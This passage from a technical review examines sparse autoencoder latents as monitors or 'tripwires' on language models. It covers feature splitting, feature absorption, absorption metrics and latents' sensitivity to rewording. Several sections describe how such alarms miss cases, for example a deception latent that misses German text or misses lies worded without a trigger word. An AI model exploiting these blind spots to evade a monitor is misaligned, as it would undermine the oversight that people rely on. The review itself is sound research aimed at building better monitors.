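To find out whether real latents are combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of an SAE for GPT-2 Small. It learned to reconstruct each direction from a dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents, using four on average. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

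To check these breakdowns, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time on a sample of 1,000, compared with 20% for guessing. Because the four wrong options were random latents, a rough match of topic would often have been enough to answer correctly.

The meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which is a better reason to take the breakdowns seriously. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest one from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE performed only slightly worse. Specific latents in a wide dictionary therefore seem to be made up, at least partly, of general latents from a narrow one.

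The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and some of the rest could be information unique to Einstein. The result also does not prove that GPT-2 has no separate Einstein feature, since such a feature might well lie close to the directions for "scientist" and "German".

### Why there is no natural width at which to stop

Later results give little reason to expect that new latents will stop appearing as an operator widens the dictionary. They would stop if Bricken and colleagues were right that splitting leads towards a final set of true features. A dictionary needs more live latents to capture rarer concepts, and text contains very many rare concepts. Covering combinations of attributes takes still more latents. If a model represents three attributes with ten possible values each, a dictionary needs 30 latents to cover the values separately but 1,000 to cover every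 combination.

Both kinds of growth happen together, so an increase in the number of latents doesn't show whether the dictionary is covering missing concepts or splitting ones it already covered. Reconstruction error doesn't show this either. Gao and colleagues note that comparing the error of SAEs of different widths is unfair, because a wider SAE has more freedom in how it represents each activation.

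The error could level off while many rare concepts still had no latent, because it may be approaching a floor above zero. The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted to their results worked much better with such a floor, and they suspect that part of the activation may be noise that no dictionary captures efficiently.

Tests on labelled tasks don't identify a best width either. Leask and colleagues trained probes on single latents from SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents, using eight datasets. Wider dictionaries helped on some datasets but not others, and the relationship was irregular. The probes used the latents' actual activations, which may be one reason why width helped less consistently than in the tests by Gao and colleagues. Latents in wider dictionaries also tend to respond less reliably when the wording changes. Leask and colleagues conclude that users should try several widths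 and choose the one that suits the task, but they give no rule for choosing.

### Assembling the set for a monitor

If a split is clean, combining latents repairs it. The recall of a group that triggers when any member fires is

$$\text{recall} = 1 - \text{share of true cases on which every latent in the group is silent}$$

A lowercase latent and an uppercase latent can therefore cover a letter completely together, even though each misses many words. The combined alarm also goes off whenever any of its latents gives a false alarm, including any latents that merged with a neighbouring concept.

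Measuring the share of a concept's cases on which none of the collected latents fire requires labelled examples. These should vary in language, setting and form, because a concept can split along any of them. For example, Templeton and colleagues found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that fired on misspelled variable names in Python, C and Scheme, and on errors such as division by zero, but not on a spelling mistake in an English sentence. They suspect that many other latents represent other kinds of coding error.

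An operator can look for candidate latents in three ways and pool the results. A k-sparse probe ranks latents by how much they help classify the labelled cases. Running true cases through the model and listing the strongest latents on each can find latents that matter for only a few cases, which a probe trained on the whole collection may miss. Comparing decoder directions finds the neighbours of a latent the operator already trusts, but these include latents for related concepts. For example, Templeton and colleagues found latents for Alcatraz and Lake Tahoe near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

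The operator then keeps adding candidates as long as they raise recall on cases not used in the search, while holding the whole group's false positive rate fixed. If the group still misses some true cases, searching further may not help, because the missing latent may not exist at that dictionary width, as with the London boroughs that had none.

A set collected this way applies to only one SAE, because latent numbers don't carry over to another. Even when Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same width, 6% of latents had no close counterpart, which would be about 3,900 in an SAE with 65,000 latents. Moving to a wider SAE changes much more, because a latent in the set may have split into several or merged with one outside it. The operator can start the new set from the linked groups found by stitching, which show which new latents share a direction with the old ones. These groups leave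 out any new latent below the similarity threshold, so the operator has to run the labelled cases again.

A new model also requires a new SAE, possibly a wider one. Gao and colleagues found that larger models within the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error with the same number of latents active on each token.

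## Feature absorption and how to find the cases a latent misses

A group of latents that covers every obvious kind of case can still have gaps because of feature absorption. A general latent stays at zero on certain cases, while a more specific latent fires there and supplies the general concept's direction along with its own. Splitting usually divides a concept along recognisable lines, such as uppercase and lowercase, but the cases lost to absorption may have nothing obvious in common. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, gives the example of a latent for words starting with S that fires on 95% of them and misses an arbitrary 5%. Someone who tried 20 such words at random would have a 36% chance of seeing no failure.

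### Why training favours absorption

Absorption arises most easily when one feature implies another. Every elephant is an animal, so a model that represents "elephant" on a token may represent "animal" there too. The general feature is called the parent and the specific one the child. An SAE could reconstruct both features by activating an animal latent and an elephant latent on every elephant token. But if the elephant latent's decoder direction includes the animal direction, the SAE can get the same reconstruction with the animal latent at zero. Training favours this second solution because it uses fewer active latents.

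Chanin and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) demonstrated this with four artificial features at right angles to one another and an SAE with four latents. The parent feature was present on 25% of inputs, and each of the other three on 5%. When all four occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each and recovered them perfectly. The researchers then made one of the three, the child, occur only alongside the parent, still on 5% of inputs. The parent latent kept the right decoder direction but stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the child latent's decoder direction became a mixture of parent and child.

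The parent now occurred without the child on 20% of inputs and with it on 5%, so the parent latent's recall was 20/25, or 80%. Its precision was still perfect and its decoder direction still matched the true feature perfectly, so an operator who checked only those two things would find nothing wrong.

The 80% figure also depends on how common the child is. If the child were present in 90% of the parent's cases in live traffic, the same latent would catch only 10% of the parent's cases. Recall measured on ordinary text can therefore greatly overestimate recall in a setting where most cases are absorbed.

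Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the training loss in this situation. Let $\mathbf{f}_1$ be the parent's direction and $\mathbf{f}_2$ the child's, both of length one and at right angles, and let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The two latents have these weights:

| Latent | Encoder row | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | $\mathbf{f}_1 - \delta\mathbf{f}_2$ | $\mathbf{f}_1$ |
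| Child | $\mathbf{f}_2$ | $\mathbf{f}_2 + \delta\mathbf{f}_1$ |

When only the parent is present, the parent latent fires at strength 1 and the child latent stays at zero, so the output is $\mathbf{f}_1$, as it should be. When both are present, the parent latent fires at 1 − δ and the child latent at 1, which gives

$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{f}_1 + (\mathbf{f}_2 + \delta\,\mathbf{f}_1) = \mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2$$

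The reconstruction is perfect for every value of δ. Only the total strength of the latents changes, and the L1 penalty is proportional to that total. It is 1 when the parent is alone and 2 − δ when both are present. If these two situations have probabilities $p_{10}$ and $p_{11}$, the average is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

This falls steadily as δ rises, as long as the child ever occurs. In the toy model it drops from 0.30 with no absorption to 0.25 with full absorption, where the parent latent does not activate on any of the child's cases.

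The proof compares SAEs within one family of weights, so it shows that the training objective favors absorption, not that training must end up there. It also lets the child latent's decoder direction grow longer as δ rises, whereas many SAEs fix that length at one. Under that restriction, the child latent has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. Total activation when both features are present then falls from 2 to about 1.41 instead of to 1, so the objective still favors absorption, but less strongly.

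SAEs without an L1 penalty have a similar incentive. A TopK SAE limits how many latents can be active, so when a parent latent is off, another latent can fire and improve the reconstruction. The parent has to be fully off, because a weakly active latent still counts toward the limit. Chanin and colleagues found clear absorption in a toy SAE of this kind, with 12 features and an average of two active latents per input.

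A latent can miss cases even when neither concept implies the other. If a model represents "deception" and "written in German" as separate features, an SAE could learn latents for their combinations, as with the colours and shapes described earlier. A latent for deception in languages other than German would look like a general deception latent to anyone who tested it only in English.

### Partial absorption

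In the first toy model, every feature had a strength of exactly 1 when present. Chanin and colleagues then let the parent feature's strength vary slightly. This produced partial absorption, in which the parent latent still fired on some of the child's cases, but weakly.

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
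| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child latent adds parent and child in a fixed proportion, so it can't follow changes in the parent's strength. If its decoder direction has length one, the numbers imply that it contributes about 0.78 of the parent's direction each time. The parent latent supplies the rest: 0.22 when the parent's strength is 1.00, 0.12 when it is 0.90, and nothing when it is 0.75. The parent latent's activation therefore measures only how far the parent's strength exceeds the child latent's contribution, rather than the parent's full strength.

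A tripwire with a threshold of 0.5 would catch the parent when it was alone and miss it in all three rows where the child was present. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would catch two of those three cases, probably with more false alarms, but no threshold would catch the last one.

Partial absorption also appeared when Chanin and colleagues let the child occur without the parent 5% of the time. The parent latent fired at 1.00 when the parent was alone and at 0.67 when the child was also present. With a stronger sparsity penalty, the parent latent in a similar toy model can fail to fire at all when both are present. An operator could cover those cases by adding the child latent to the alarm, but this would cause a false alarm whenever the child occurs alone.

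### The latent that skips "short"

Chanin and colleagues found a clear example in an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on nearly every S word in a sample prompt but not on "short", even though a linear probe could detect the initial S from the activation and the model could name the letter. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that one word, such as "short" and "SHORT", fired instead.

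On "short", latents 1085 and 6510 added similar amounts of the "starts with S" direction. Latent 1085 has a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of only 0.12 to the probe's direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly. A latent's contribution depends on both its activation and its direction, so an operator who ranked latents by direction alone would wrongly put 1085 far below 6510.

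Two ablations tested whether the model used this contribution. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered the model's score for the correct letter, measured against the wrong letters, by more than 6 points, while zeroing any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect, so the model had been relying on the part of the latent that pointed towards S.

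Adding latent 1085 to an alarm for words starting with S would catch the missed cases of "short" without causing false alarms, since every variant of "short" starts with S. But it would fix the gap only for that word. If many words have their own absorbing latents, someone would have to find most of those latents and add them to the alarm.

### How width and sparsity change absorption

Absorption generally gets worse as an SAE gets wider or sparser. Chanin and colleagues found both trends in the SAEs that Google DeepMind published for Gemma 2 2B. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including their own for small Qwen and Llama models. Karvonen and colleagues trained seven SAE designs at widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Absorption increased with width in all seven designs, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general and specific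 latents at separate levels.

Absorption can be much more common in sparser SAEs. In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* (August 2026), Jakub Dvořák measured absorption of first letters at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The rate was 12.7% in an SAE with an L0 of 22 and 1.0% in one with an L0 of 445.

An operator can't simply choose the least sparse SAE, because its latents tend to have low precision. Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in those with a high L0. Average F1 was best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and about 50 to 100 in the second half, though the sparsest SAEs did best for rare letters such as Z. No SAE latent matched the linear probe.

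A low absorption rate doesn't guarantee good recall either. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found that in ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50, a letter's main latents fired on only 9% to 70% of its words, and that no other latent had absorbed the rest. These SAEs had no latent that properly represented the letter. Their measured absorption would be low, but an alarm built on the main latents might miss most of the words.

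### Measuring absorption by ablation

Researchers use two main metrics for absorption. The original one, from Chanin and colleagues, requires evidence that the model relies on a substitute latent:

1. Find the letter's main latents with the k-sparse splitting test described earlier (F1 threshold 0.03).
2. Collect the test words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is at zero. If a letter has more than 200 such words, use a random sample of 200.
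3. For each word, estimate how much zeroing each latent would lower the model's score for the correct letter. The researchers used integrated gradients, a method that approximates these effects without a separate run for every latent.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's.
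5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe classified correctly.

The cosine threshold excludes very little. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2 2B's activations, roughly one random direction in nine would have a cosine above 0.025 with the probe. Chanin and colleagues describe this threshold as a filter that takes little compute. The lead of 1.0 does most of the filtering, and they expect any value between 0.5 and 3.0 to work equally well.

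The absorption rate can be lower than the share of cases that the latent misses. Suppose the probe correctly classifies 1,000 words, the main latents do not fire on 100 of them, and 30 of those have one dominant substitute. The absorption rate is 3%, but the main latents miss 10% of the words. The metric leaves out words for which several latents together act as the substitute, and words on which a main latent fires weakly, so Chanin and colleagues regard their rates as underestimates.

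Ablation also stops working in the later layers. To name a word's first letter, Gemma 2 2B has to move information from the word's position to the position where it writes the answer, which happens at around layer 18. From then on, zeroing a latent at the word's position has almost no effect on the answer, even if the latent has absorbed the letter's direction. Chanin and colleagues therefore used the metric only up to layer 17 of the model's 26 layers, numbered from 0. The method also needs a prompt with a single-token answer that depends on the concept being tested. Such a prompt is easy to write for spelling but much harder for a concept such as deception.

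### Measuring absorption by projection

Karvonen and colleagues replaced ablation with a measure that works at every layer and can detect partial absorption. They ask how much each latent contributes to the probe's direction. If latent *i* has activation $f_i$ and decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, and $\mathbf{p}$ is the probe's direction with length one, the contribution is

$$c_i = f_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{p})$$

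The procedure then has four steps:

1. Find the main latents with the same splitting test, using probes of up to ten latents, and take the test words that the linear probe classifies correctly.
2. Add up the main latents' contributions to get *M*. Continue only if *M* is smaller than $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{p}$, the amount of the probe's direction in the model's activation.
3. Add up the positive contributions of other latents to get *A*. Settings can limit how many latents count, how closely each must match the probe's direction, and what share of $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{p}$ they must supply together.
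4. Give the word a score of $A/(A+M)$, or zero if it fails a condition, and average the scores over all the words from step 1.

In the partial absorption example with both features at full strength, the parent latent contributes 0.22 and the child latent about 0.78, so the score is 0.78. The ablation metric would not count this case because the parent latent is still active.

Projection scores depend heavily on the settings in step 3. Karvonen and colleagues list a minimum cosine of −1, a minimum share of 0 and no limit on the number of latents, so every positive contribution counts, which can inflate the score. Suppose 100 other latents fire with equal strength in random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions. About half would point slightly towards the probe by chance, and together they would contribute about 0.8 times one latent's strength. A main latent of the same strength with a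 cosine of 0.6 would contribute 0.6 times. The word could score above 0.5 even though no latent had absorbed the concept, because the sum leaves out the negative contributions that would roughly cancel the positive ones.

Other papers use stricter settings under the same name. *AbsTopK* (2025) requires a cosine of at least 0.025 and a share of at least 0.4, and attributes both numbers to SAEBench. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) follows SAEBench's scoring rule but allows at most three absorbing latents, each with a cosine of at least 0.1, and requires a combined share of at least 40%. It separately reports full absorption, for words on which every main latent is essentially at zero. Absorption scores from different papers are comparable only if the settings match. Some charts also show one minus the score, so that higher is better. Chanin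 left the absorption metric out of the audit of SAE benchmarks described earlier because it diagnoses one particular failure. The audit therefore doesn't show how much the score changes from run to run.

When a latent is used as a tripwire, the cases where it does not fire at all matter more than an average that also includes weak firing. Chanin and colleagues similarly argue that requiring the main latents to be completely off is better for judging whether a latent works as a classifier.

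The contributions $c_i$ can also help explain individual misses. An operator with labelled examples can take the true cases that a linear probe detects but the alarm misses, and calculate which latents contribute most to the probe's direction in each. If one latent dominates, it has probably absorbed the concept, and the operator can add it to the group and check the false positive rate again. If many latents each contribute a little, repairing the alarm would require adding many of them, and each could cause false alarms. If all the latents together contribute little, the information is mostly in the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and no choice of latents will recover it. This method finds only misses that the probe can detect.

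### What happens beyond first letters

Most measurements of absorption use first letters because the correct answer is known for every word. Dvořák tested whether the two metrics still agree on other properties. Absorption of last letters followed the same curve as absorption of first letters and was sometimes more common. The results for capitalisation were less consistent.

For this comparison, Dvořák counted a word under the projection metric only if one substitute latent dominated the others by a ratio of three. Of 130 words, 12% met this criterion, compared with 3% when a random direction replaced the probe. The same test gave 53% for spelling. The ablation metric found no absorption of capitalisation in 727 candidate words in Gemma 2 2B or in 273 in the larger Gemma 2 9B.

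Dvořák checked several ordinary explanations for the zeros. Gemma 2 9B could do the capitalisation task, with 91% accuracy. The ablation metric also worked at that layer, since it detected absorption in 4.5% of spelling cases. When Dvořák made the spelling task harder, which lowered accuracy to about 90%, the metric still detected absorption in 1.7% to 3.5% of cases.

Dvořák concludes that the projection metric over-reports absorption for capitalisation, compared with the ablation metric. This is probably because the SAE spreads this very common property over several latents. That may be a case of feature hedging, which *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes in SAEs too narrow for their data. One latent can then have the largest contribution without the model relying on it alone. The ablation metric counts absorption only when a single dominant latent substitutes for the main one, so it reports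 none in such a case. A score of zero is therefore not evidence that the main latent catches every capitalised word.

The ablation metric also has a weakness, because it partly measures how well the prompt gets the model to use what it represents. On the first-letter task, the metric's absorption rate rose from 1.1% to 3.0% as the model's accuracy rose from 53% to 97%, while the projection metric stayed at around 60%. A low ablation rate on a task the model does badly is therefore weak evidence about the SAE.

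This is a small audit by one author, on one model family and one type of SAE. The projection result for capitalisation is only slightly above the random baseline, and their uncertainty ranges just overlap. Dvořák also tested words in all capitals and common suffixes, but 9 to 33 examples of each are too few to support a conclusion. The audit is a good reason not to treat a projection score as proof of absorption outside spelling, but it doesn't establish how absorption differs between kinds of concept.

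*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* extends the first-letter test to families of concepts in GPT-2, which are closer to the categories a monitor might use. The test still requires labels marking where the general concept is present, which are easy to produce for letters and capitals but much harder for deception.

### Searching without labels

The toy model suggests a way to look for absorption without labelled cases. The parent latent and the child latent both add the parent's direction, so zeroing either should have a similar effect on later layers. Under full absorption, the two never fire on the same token. A researcher can zero each latent in turn, record how the latents of a second SAE at a later layer respond, and list the pairs of latents in the first SAE that have similar effects but never fire together.

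In trials on Gemma 2 2B, this search did not reliably find absorption. Some of the pairs seemed unrelated. Others had never fired together in about a million prompts, but did once someone wrote a suitable one. Pairs of single-word latents were also a problem. Latents for "Barack" and "Obama", for example, would have similar effects and never fire on the same token, but neither has absorbed the other. The similarity scores didn't fall into two distinct groups, so there was no natural place for a threshold.

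The method also misses absorption when the second SAE has absorbed the same feature in the same way. Zeroing the first SAE's child latent then affects only the second SAE's child latent, and zeroing the first SAE's parent latent affects only the second SAE's parent latent, so there is no overlap for the method to detect.

Chanin and colleagues suggest a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder as another clue to absorption, though they warn that it could have other causes. Under full absorption in the proof above, the parent latent's encoder row is $\mathbf{f}_1 - \mathbf{f}_2$ and its decoder direction is $\mathbf{f}_1$, so the cosine between them falls from 1 to 0.71. Such a mismatch could help an operator decide which latents to examine first, but confirming a missed case still requires an example in which the concept is present.

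### How far the theory extends

Two theoretical papers from 2026 are relevant to the toy model. The first, *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), uses "absorption" for a different outcome, in which an SAE represents a family of concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, with one latent for their shared direction instead of one for each concept. This could help an alarm on the general concept, but an alarm on one specific concept would have to rely on a latent that fires on the whole family.

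The paper derives when this happens. Each child's direction is the shared direction plus a part of its own with length α, and *k* children are present at once. The SAE pays λ for every active latent. Separate child latents reconstruct the activation perfectly at a cost of λ*k*. A single parent latent costs only λ but loses the children's individual parts, which adds an error of α²*k*. The single latent is cheaper when

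$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With α² = 0.25, the boundary is at 0.5 for two children and 0.33 for four. When only one child is present, the parent latent is never the better option, because both options use one latent and the parent's reconstruction is worse. The formula can't predict the "short" case for this reason, since each token there has only one specific word. *HiPACE* lists latents skipping particular cases as a separate phenomenon that its theorem doesn't cover.

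The boundary matched direct cost calculations to within 15% in all 30 artificial settings tested, and trained TopK SAEs came close to it in 12 of 16. The evidence from a real model, Pythia-160m, is more indirect. The researchers' preregistered measure gave a correlation of +0.41, in the wrong direction, which they traced to differences in family size. They then developed a new measure on one set of word families and fixed it before testing it on others. It gave correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 at two layers, in the predicted direction. This supports the idea that SAE dictionaries reflect families of concepts, but the researchers didn't look for cases where a general latent fails to activate.

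In the second paper, *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) questions whether training produces the arrangement in the toy model at all. Plascencia created 64-dimensional activations from 256 known features and varied the share of features that formed parent–child pairs from none to all. With no pairs, about eight features were present at a time. Plascencia then counted how often an SAE recovered all the features and how often it merged two of them into one latent, as the child latent does in the toy model.

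Neither happened in any of 200 training runs, or in 3,300 further runs with a more common training method. The SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but most of their latents didn't match individual features. In the main set of runs, the typical feature's best match had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to 0.7, while recovery required 0.95. The proportion of latents active at once was 10 to 28 times the proportion of features present. Plascencia calls this a diffuse phase. Changing the share of paired features had little effect, but it also made the child features rarer, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

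The diffuse phase doesn't refute the evidence from Gemma. In Plascencia's main runs, between 23% and 48% of latents were active on a typical input, compared with about one in 800 in the 65,000-latent SAE described earlier. All the runs also used the basic L1 design. Gemma's SAEs have latents that closely match first letters, and the ablations on "short" show another latent substituting for one of them. Plascencia's result does weaken the case for using a proof about two isolated features to predict how much absorption a trained SAE has. A low reconstruction error is also no evidence that an alarm's latent fires when it should.

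## Testing whether a latent survives rewording

The dependable ways to find absorbed cases need labelled examples, which are scarce for a concept such as deception. Another test starts from text on which a latent fires and measures the latent's sensitivity, which is the probability that it also fires on other text with a similar meaning. Nobody has to define the concept or label any cases, so a researcher can test thousands of latents.

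An early version of the test, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), still began with a description of each concept. Claude read 160,000 short snippets of text and rated their relevance to topics such as brain sciences and transit infrastructure, for which Templeton and colleagues had found latents. Those latents usually did not fire, even on snippets that Claude rated 9 or 10 out of 10. The misses are hard to interpret because the description may be broader than the latent. For example, the transit latent did not fire on a snippet about ring roads and methods of boring tunnels, topics it may never have represented.

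### Writing new texts for each latent

Tian and colleagues did without descriptions. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run 2 million tokens of ordinary text through the model and collect 15 passages that activate the latent. Ten are the strongest, and the other five come from a random draw that favours strong activations. Each passage keeps ten tokens on either side of the activating token.
2. Show the passages to GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating tokens marked, and ask for new passages that share whatever the examples have in common.
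3. Run ten new passages through the model and the SAE.
4. Record the share on which the latent fires.

When the researchers added an automatically generated description of the latent to the prompt, the new passages became less likely to activate it. They suspect this was because the descriptions were sometimes too general and imprecise.

A low score could simply mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. To check this, human raters compared individual passages with a latent's real examples, without knowing each passage's source. Of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate their latent, the raters called 79% indistinguishable from the real examples and only one unrelated. For comparison, they called 83% of passages that were real examples indistinguishable. Poor imitations are therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures, although one of the paper's authors helped with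 the rating and the check covered only latents with accurate labels.

Average sensitivity was high but fell as the SAEs got wider. In Google DeepMind's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, it fell from 0.92–0.94 at a width of about 65,000 to 0.85–0.87 at 1 million. It also fell with width in all seven SAE designs from SAEBench, including the Matryoshka SAEs.

Despite these averages, a minority of latents often fail. In one SAE with 1 million latents, 1,347 of the tested latents had labels that predicted their activations well. Of these, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. An operator who chose a latent by its label would not know that it had this problem. Comparing decoder directions wouldn't help either, because the correlation between a latent's sensitivity and its similarity to its nearest neighbour was only 0.06.

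### What a high score leaves open

The averages cover only some of the latents. Tian and colleagues excluded any latent that supplied fewer than 15 passages, and any that stopped firing on more than a tenth of its passages when those were shortened. The second rule keeps a latent from looking insensitive merely because the shortened passages left out context it needed. But it also removes latents that depend on long context, as a latent for deception might. Filtering removed 51% of the latents at a width of 65,000 and 79% at 1 million. In the smaller SAEs from SAEBench, it raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. Average sensitivity fell with width at every cutoff the researchers tried, but nobody knows how sensitive the excluded latents are.

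Ten passages also give only a rough score for a single latent. A latent that fires on all ten could still have a true sensitivity as low as about 0.74, at 95% confidence. An operator would need to see it fire on 59 independent passages in a row to be 95% sure that its sensitivity is above 0.95.

Sensitivity also differs from recall, because it covers only cases like those the latent already catches. GPT-4.1-mini is prompted to avoid kinds of variation that the examples lack. If a deception latent fires only on English text, its examples will all be in English, and so will the new passages. The latent could score 1.0 on sensitivity and still miss every case of deception in German.

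The test can miss absorption in the same way. The latent for words starting with S doesn't fire on "short", so "short" won't be among its examples, and a language model asked to write similar text may never use the word. A high score therefore doesn't show that a latent fires on most cases of a concept, though a low score is good evidence that it is unreliable.

### Competition at the cutoff in TopK SAEs

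Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, had GPT-4o reword ordinary texts and counted how often a latent that fired on the original also fired on the paraphrase. The latents came from TopK SAEs they trained on GPT-2 Small at three widths, from 3,072 to 12,288, with *k* set to 32, 64 or 128.

Sensitivity depended far more on the number of active latents (*k*) than on width. Among latents the paper calls rare, which fire on 0.5% to 5% of activations, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 at *k* = 32 to 0.591 at 64 and 0.497 at 128. Across the three widths, it stayed between 0.570 and 0.589. Reconstruction improved as *k* rose, so choosing *k* to minimize reconstruction error would select the setting with the least sensitive rare latents.

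The explanation that Huang and colleagues propose is competition between latents for the *k* active places. If the encoder gives latent *i* the score $a_i$, its margin is

$$m_i = a_i - a_{-i,(k)}$$

where $a_{-i,(k)}$ is the *k*-th highest score among all the other latents. The SAE selects the latent only if this margin is positive. If a paraphrase changes the margin by $\eta_i$, the latent loses its place when $\eta_i < -m_i$. This can happen even if its own score stays the same, because other latents may overtake it.

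A larger *k* moves the cutoff down to where many latents have almost equal scores. At *k* = 32, the scores just above and just below the cutoff differed by less than 0.01 on 10% of texts, and at *k* = 128 this rose to 54%. When the researchers sorted active latents into eight groups by their margin above the cutoff, 94% of those in the nearest group failed to fire on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% in the farthest. A JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern, with losses falling from 62% for latents nearest their thresholds to 1.5% for those farthest away. An operator can therefore treat a small margin as a warning that a latent may stop firing when the text is reworded.

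Some of the losses at *k* = 128 may come from weak activation alone rather than from competition between latents. TopK SAEs also set negative scores to zero, and at large *k* the cutoff is often negative. When it is, a latent turns off only if its own score falls to zero or below, however high the other latents score.

A bigger problem is that Huang and colleagues averaged the activations of up to 64 tokens and ran the SAE on the average, although they had trained it on single tokens. In one check, rare latents that had fired on a text fired on its paraphrase 69% of the time, but they also fired on a paraphrase of a different text 45% of the time. Much of the measured sensitivity therefore has little to do with meaning. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, compared several ways of reading latents from a sentence and found that averaging gave erratic results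 from layer to layer. Huang and colleagues also report two sensitivities, 0.585 and 0.454, for what appears to be the same baseline, so their trends are more trustworthy than their exact figures.

### Training latents to stay above the cutoff

Huang and colleagues also tried to repair the problem during training, with a method they call pairwise rank stabilization. It uses pairs of texts, an original *x* and a paraphrase *x′*, and adds this term to the loss:

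$$\lambda \cdot \operatorname{mean}_i\,\max\bigl(0,\ \gamma - (a_i(x') - B(x'))\bigr)$$

The mean is over the latents that fired on the original. *B* is a smoothed average of the scores just below the cutoff on the paraphrase, and the best version used eight scores. The term is zero for any latent whose score exceeds *B* by at least γ, which the researchers set to 0.01. Otherwise, training raises the latent's score or lowers the scores averaged in *B*.

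On 856 texts not used to design the method, the sensitivity of rare latents rose by 8.83 percentage points, from 0.467 to 0.555, while reconstruction error barely changed. The repaired latents still failed on 44% of paraphrases. In other models, sensitivity rose by only 1.7 points (a small Qwen model) or fell by 0.8 points (Gemma 2 9B).

The repair made rare latents fire more often on true paraphrases (up from 69% to 76%), but also on unrelated text (up from 45% to 51%). Lowering an alarm's threshold also raises both rates, so we would need to compare recall at the same false positive rate to know whether the repair does anything more.

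### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies reach different conclusions about both width and the number of active latents, but they tested different things.

| | Tian and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main SAEs | JumpReLU, about 65,000 to 1 million latents | TopK, 3,072 to 12,288 latents |
| Latents averaged | All that passed the filters | Those active on 0.5% to 5% of activations |
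| Starting cases | Mostly the strongest activations | Any text on which the latent fires |
| Test texts | New texts with the same pattern | Paraphrases |
| Effect of greater width | Lower sensitivity | Almost none |
| Effect of more active latents | Slightly higher sensitivity | Lower sensitivity |

The two studies' results on width may conflict less than they seem to. Their main SAEs have very different widths, although the decline that Tian and colleagues found in the SAEBench SAEs starts from a width of only about 4,000. When Huang and colleagues trained larger SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, increasing the width from 16,384 to 65,536 latents at the same *k* lowered the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.672 to 0.647, a small drop in the direction that Tian and colleagues found.

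The disagreement over the number of active latents is harder to resolve. SAE design can't fully explain it, because Tian and colleagues found the same upward trend, with more noise, across seven designs that included TopK. The choice of starting cases probably matters more. Raising *k* lets a latent fire on cases where it had just missed the cutoff. Those weak activations are easily lost, so they lower an average over every case but have much less effect on a test that starts mostly from a latent's strongest examples.

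The fixed definition of "rare" may also contribute. Latents fire more often as *k* rises, so some move out of the 0.5% to 5% band and others move in. The averages at *k* = 32 and *k* = 128 therefore cover partly different sets of latents.

Sensitivity can also fall while recall improves. Suppose 100 texts contain a concept. At a small *k*, a latent fires on 40 of them and on paraphrases of 36 of those, so its sensitivity is 90%. At a larger *k*, it fires on 20 more texts, but on paraphrases of only ten of those. Its sensitivity falls to 46 out of 60, or 77%, while its recall rises from 40% to 60%. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found that a higher L0 increased recall but reduced precision on artificial data with known features. Since absorption also gets worse as L0 falls, the results on TopK SAEs are a poor reason to choose a very sparse SAE for a tripwire.

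Paraphrases are a harder test than new texts for latents tied to a particular word. One latent in the study by Tian and colleagues fired on the word "resource", mostly in programming text, and the new passages written for it also contained that word. If a paraphrase replaced "resource" with "asset", the latent should not fire. Huang and colleagues accept that some of their losses may be of this kind. Such losses still matter for a deception alarm, because people and models can lie without using any particular word.

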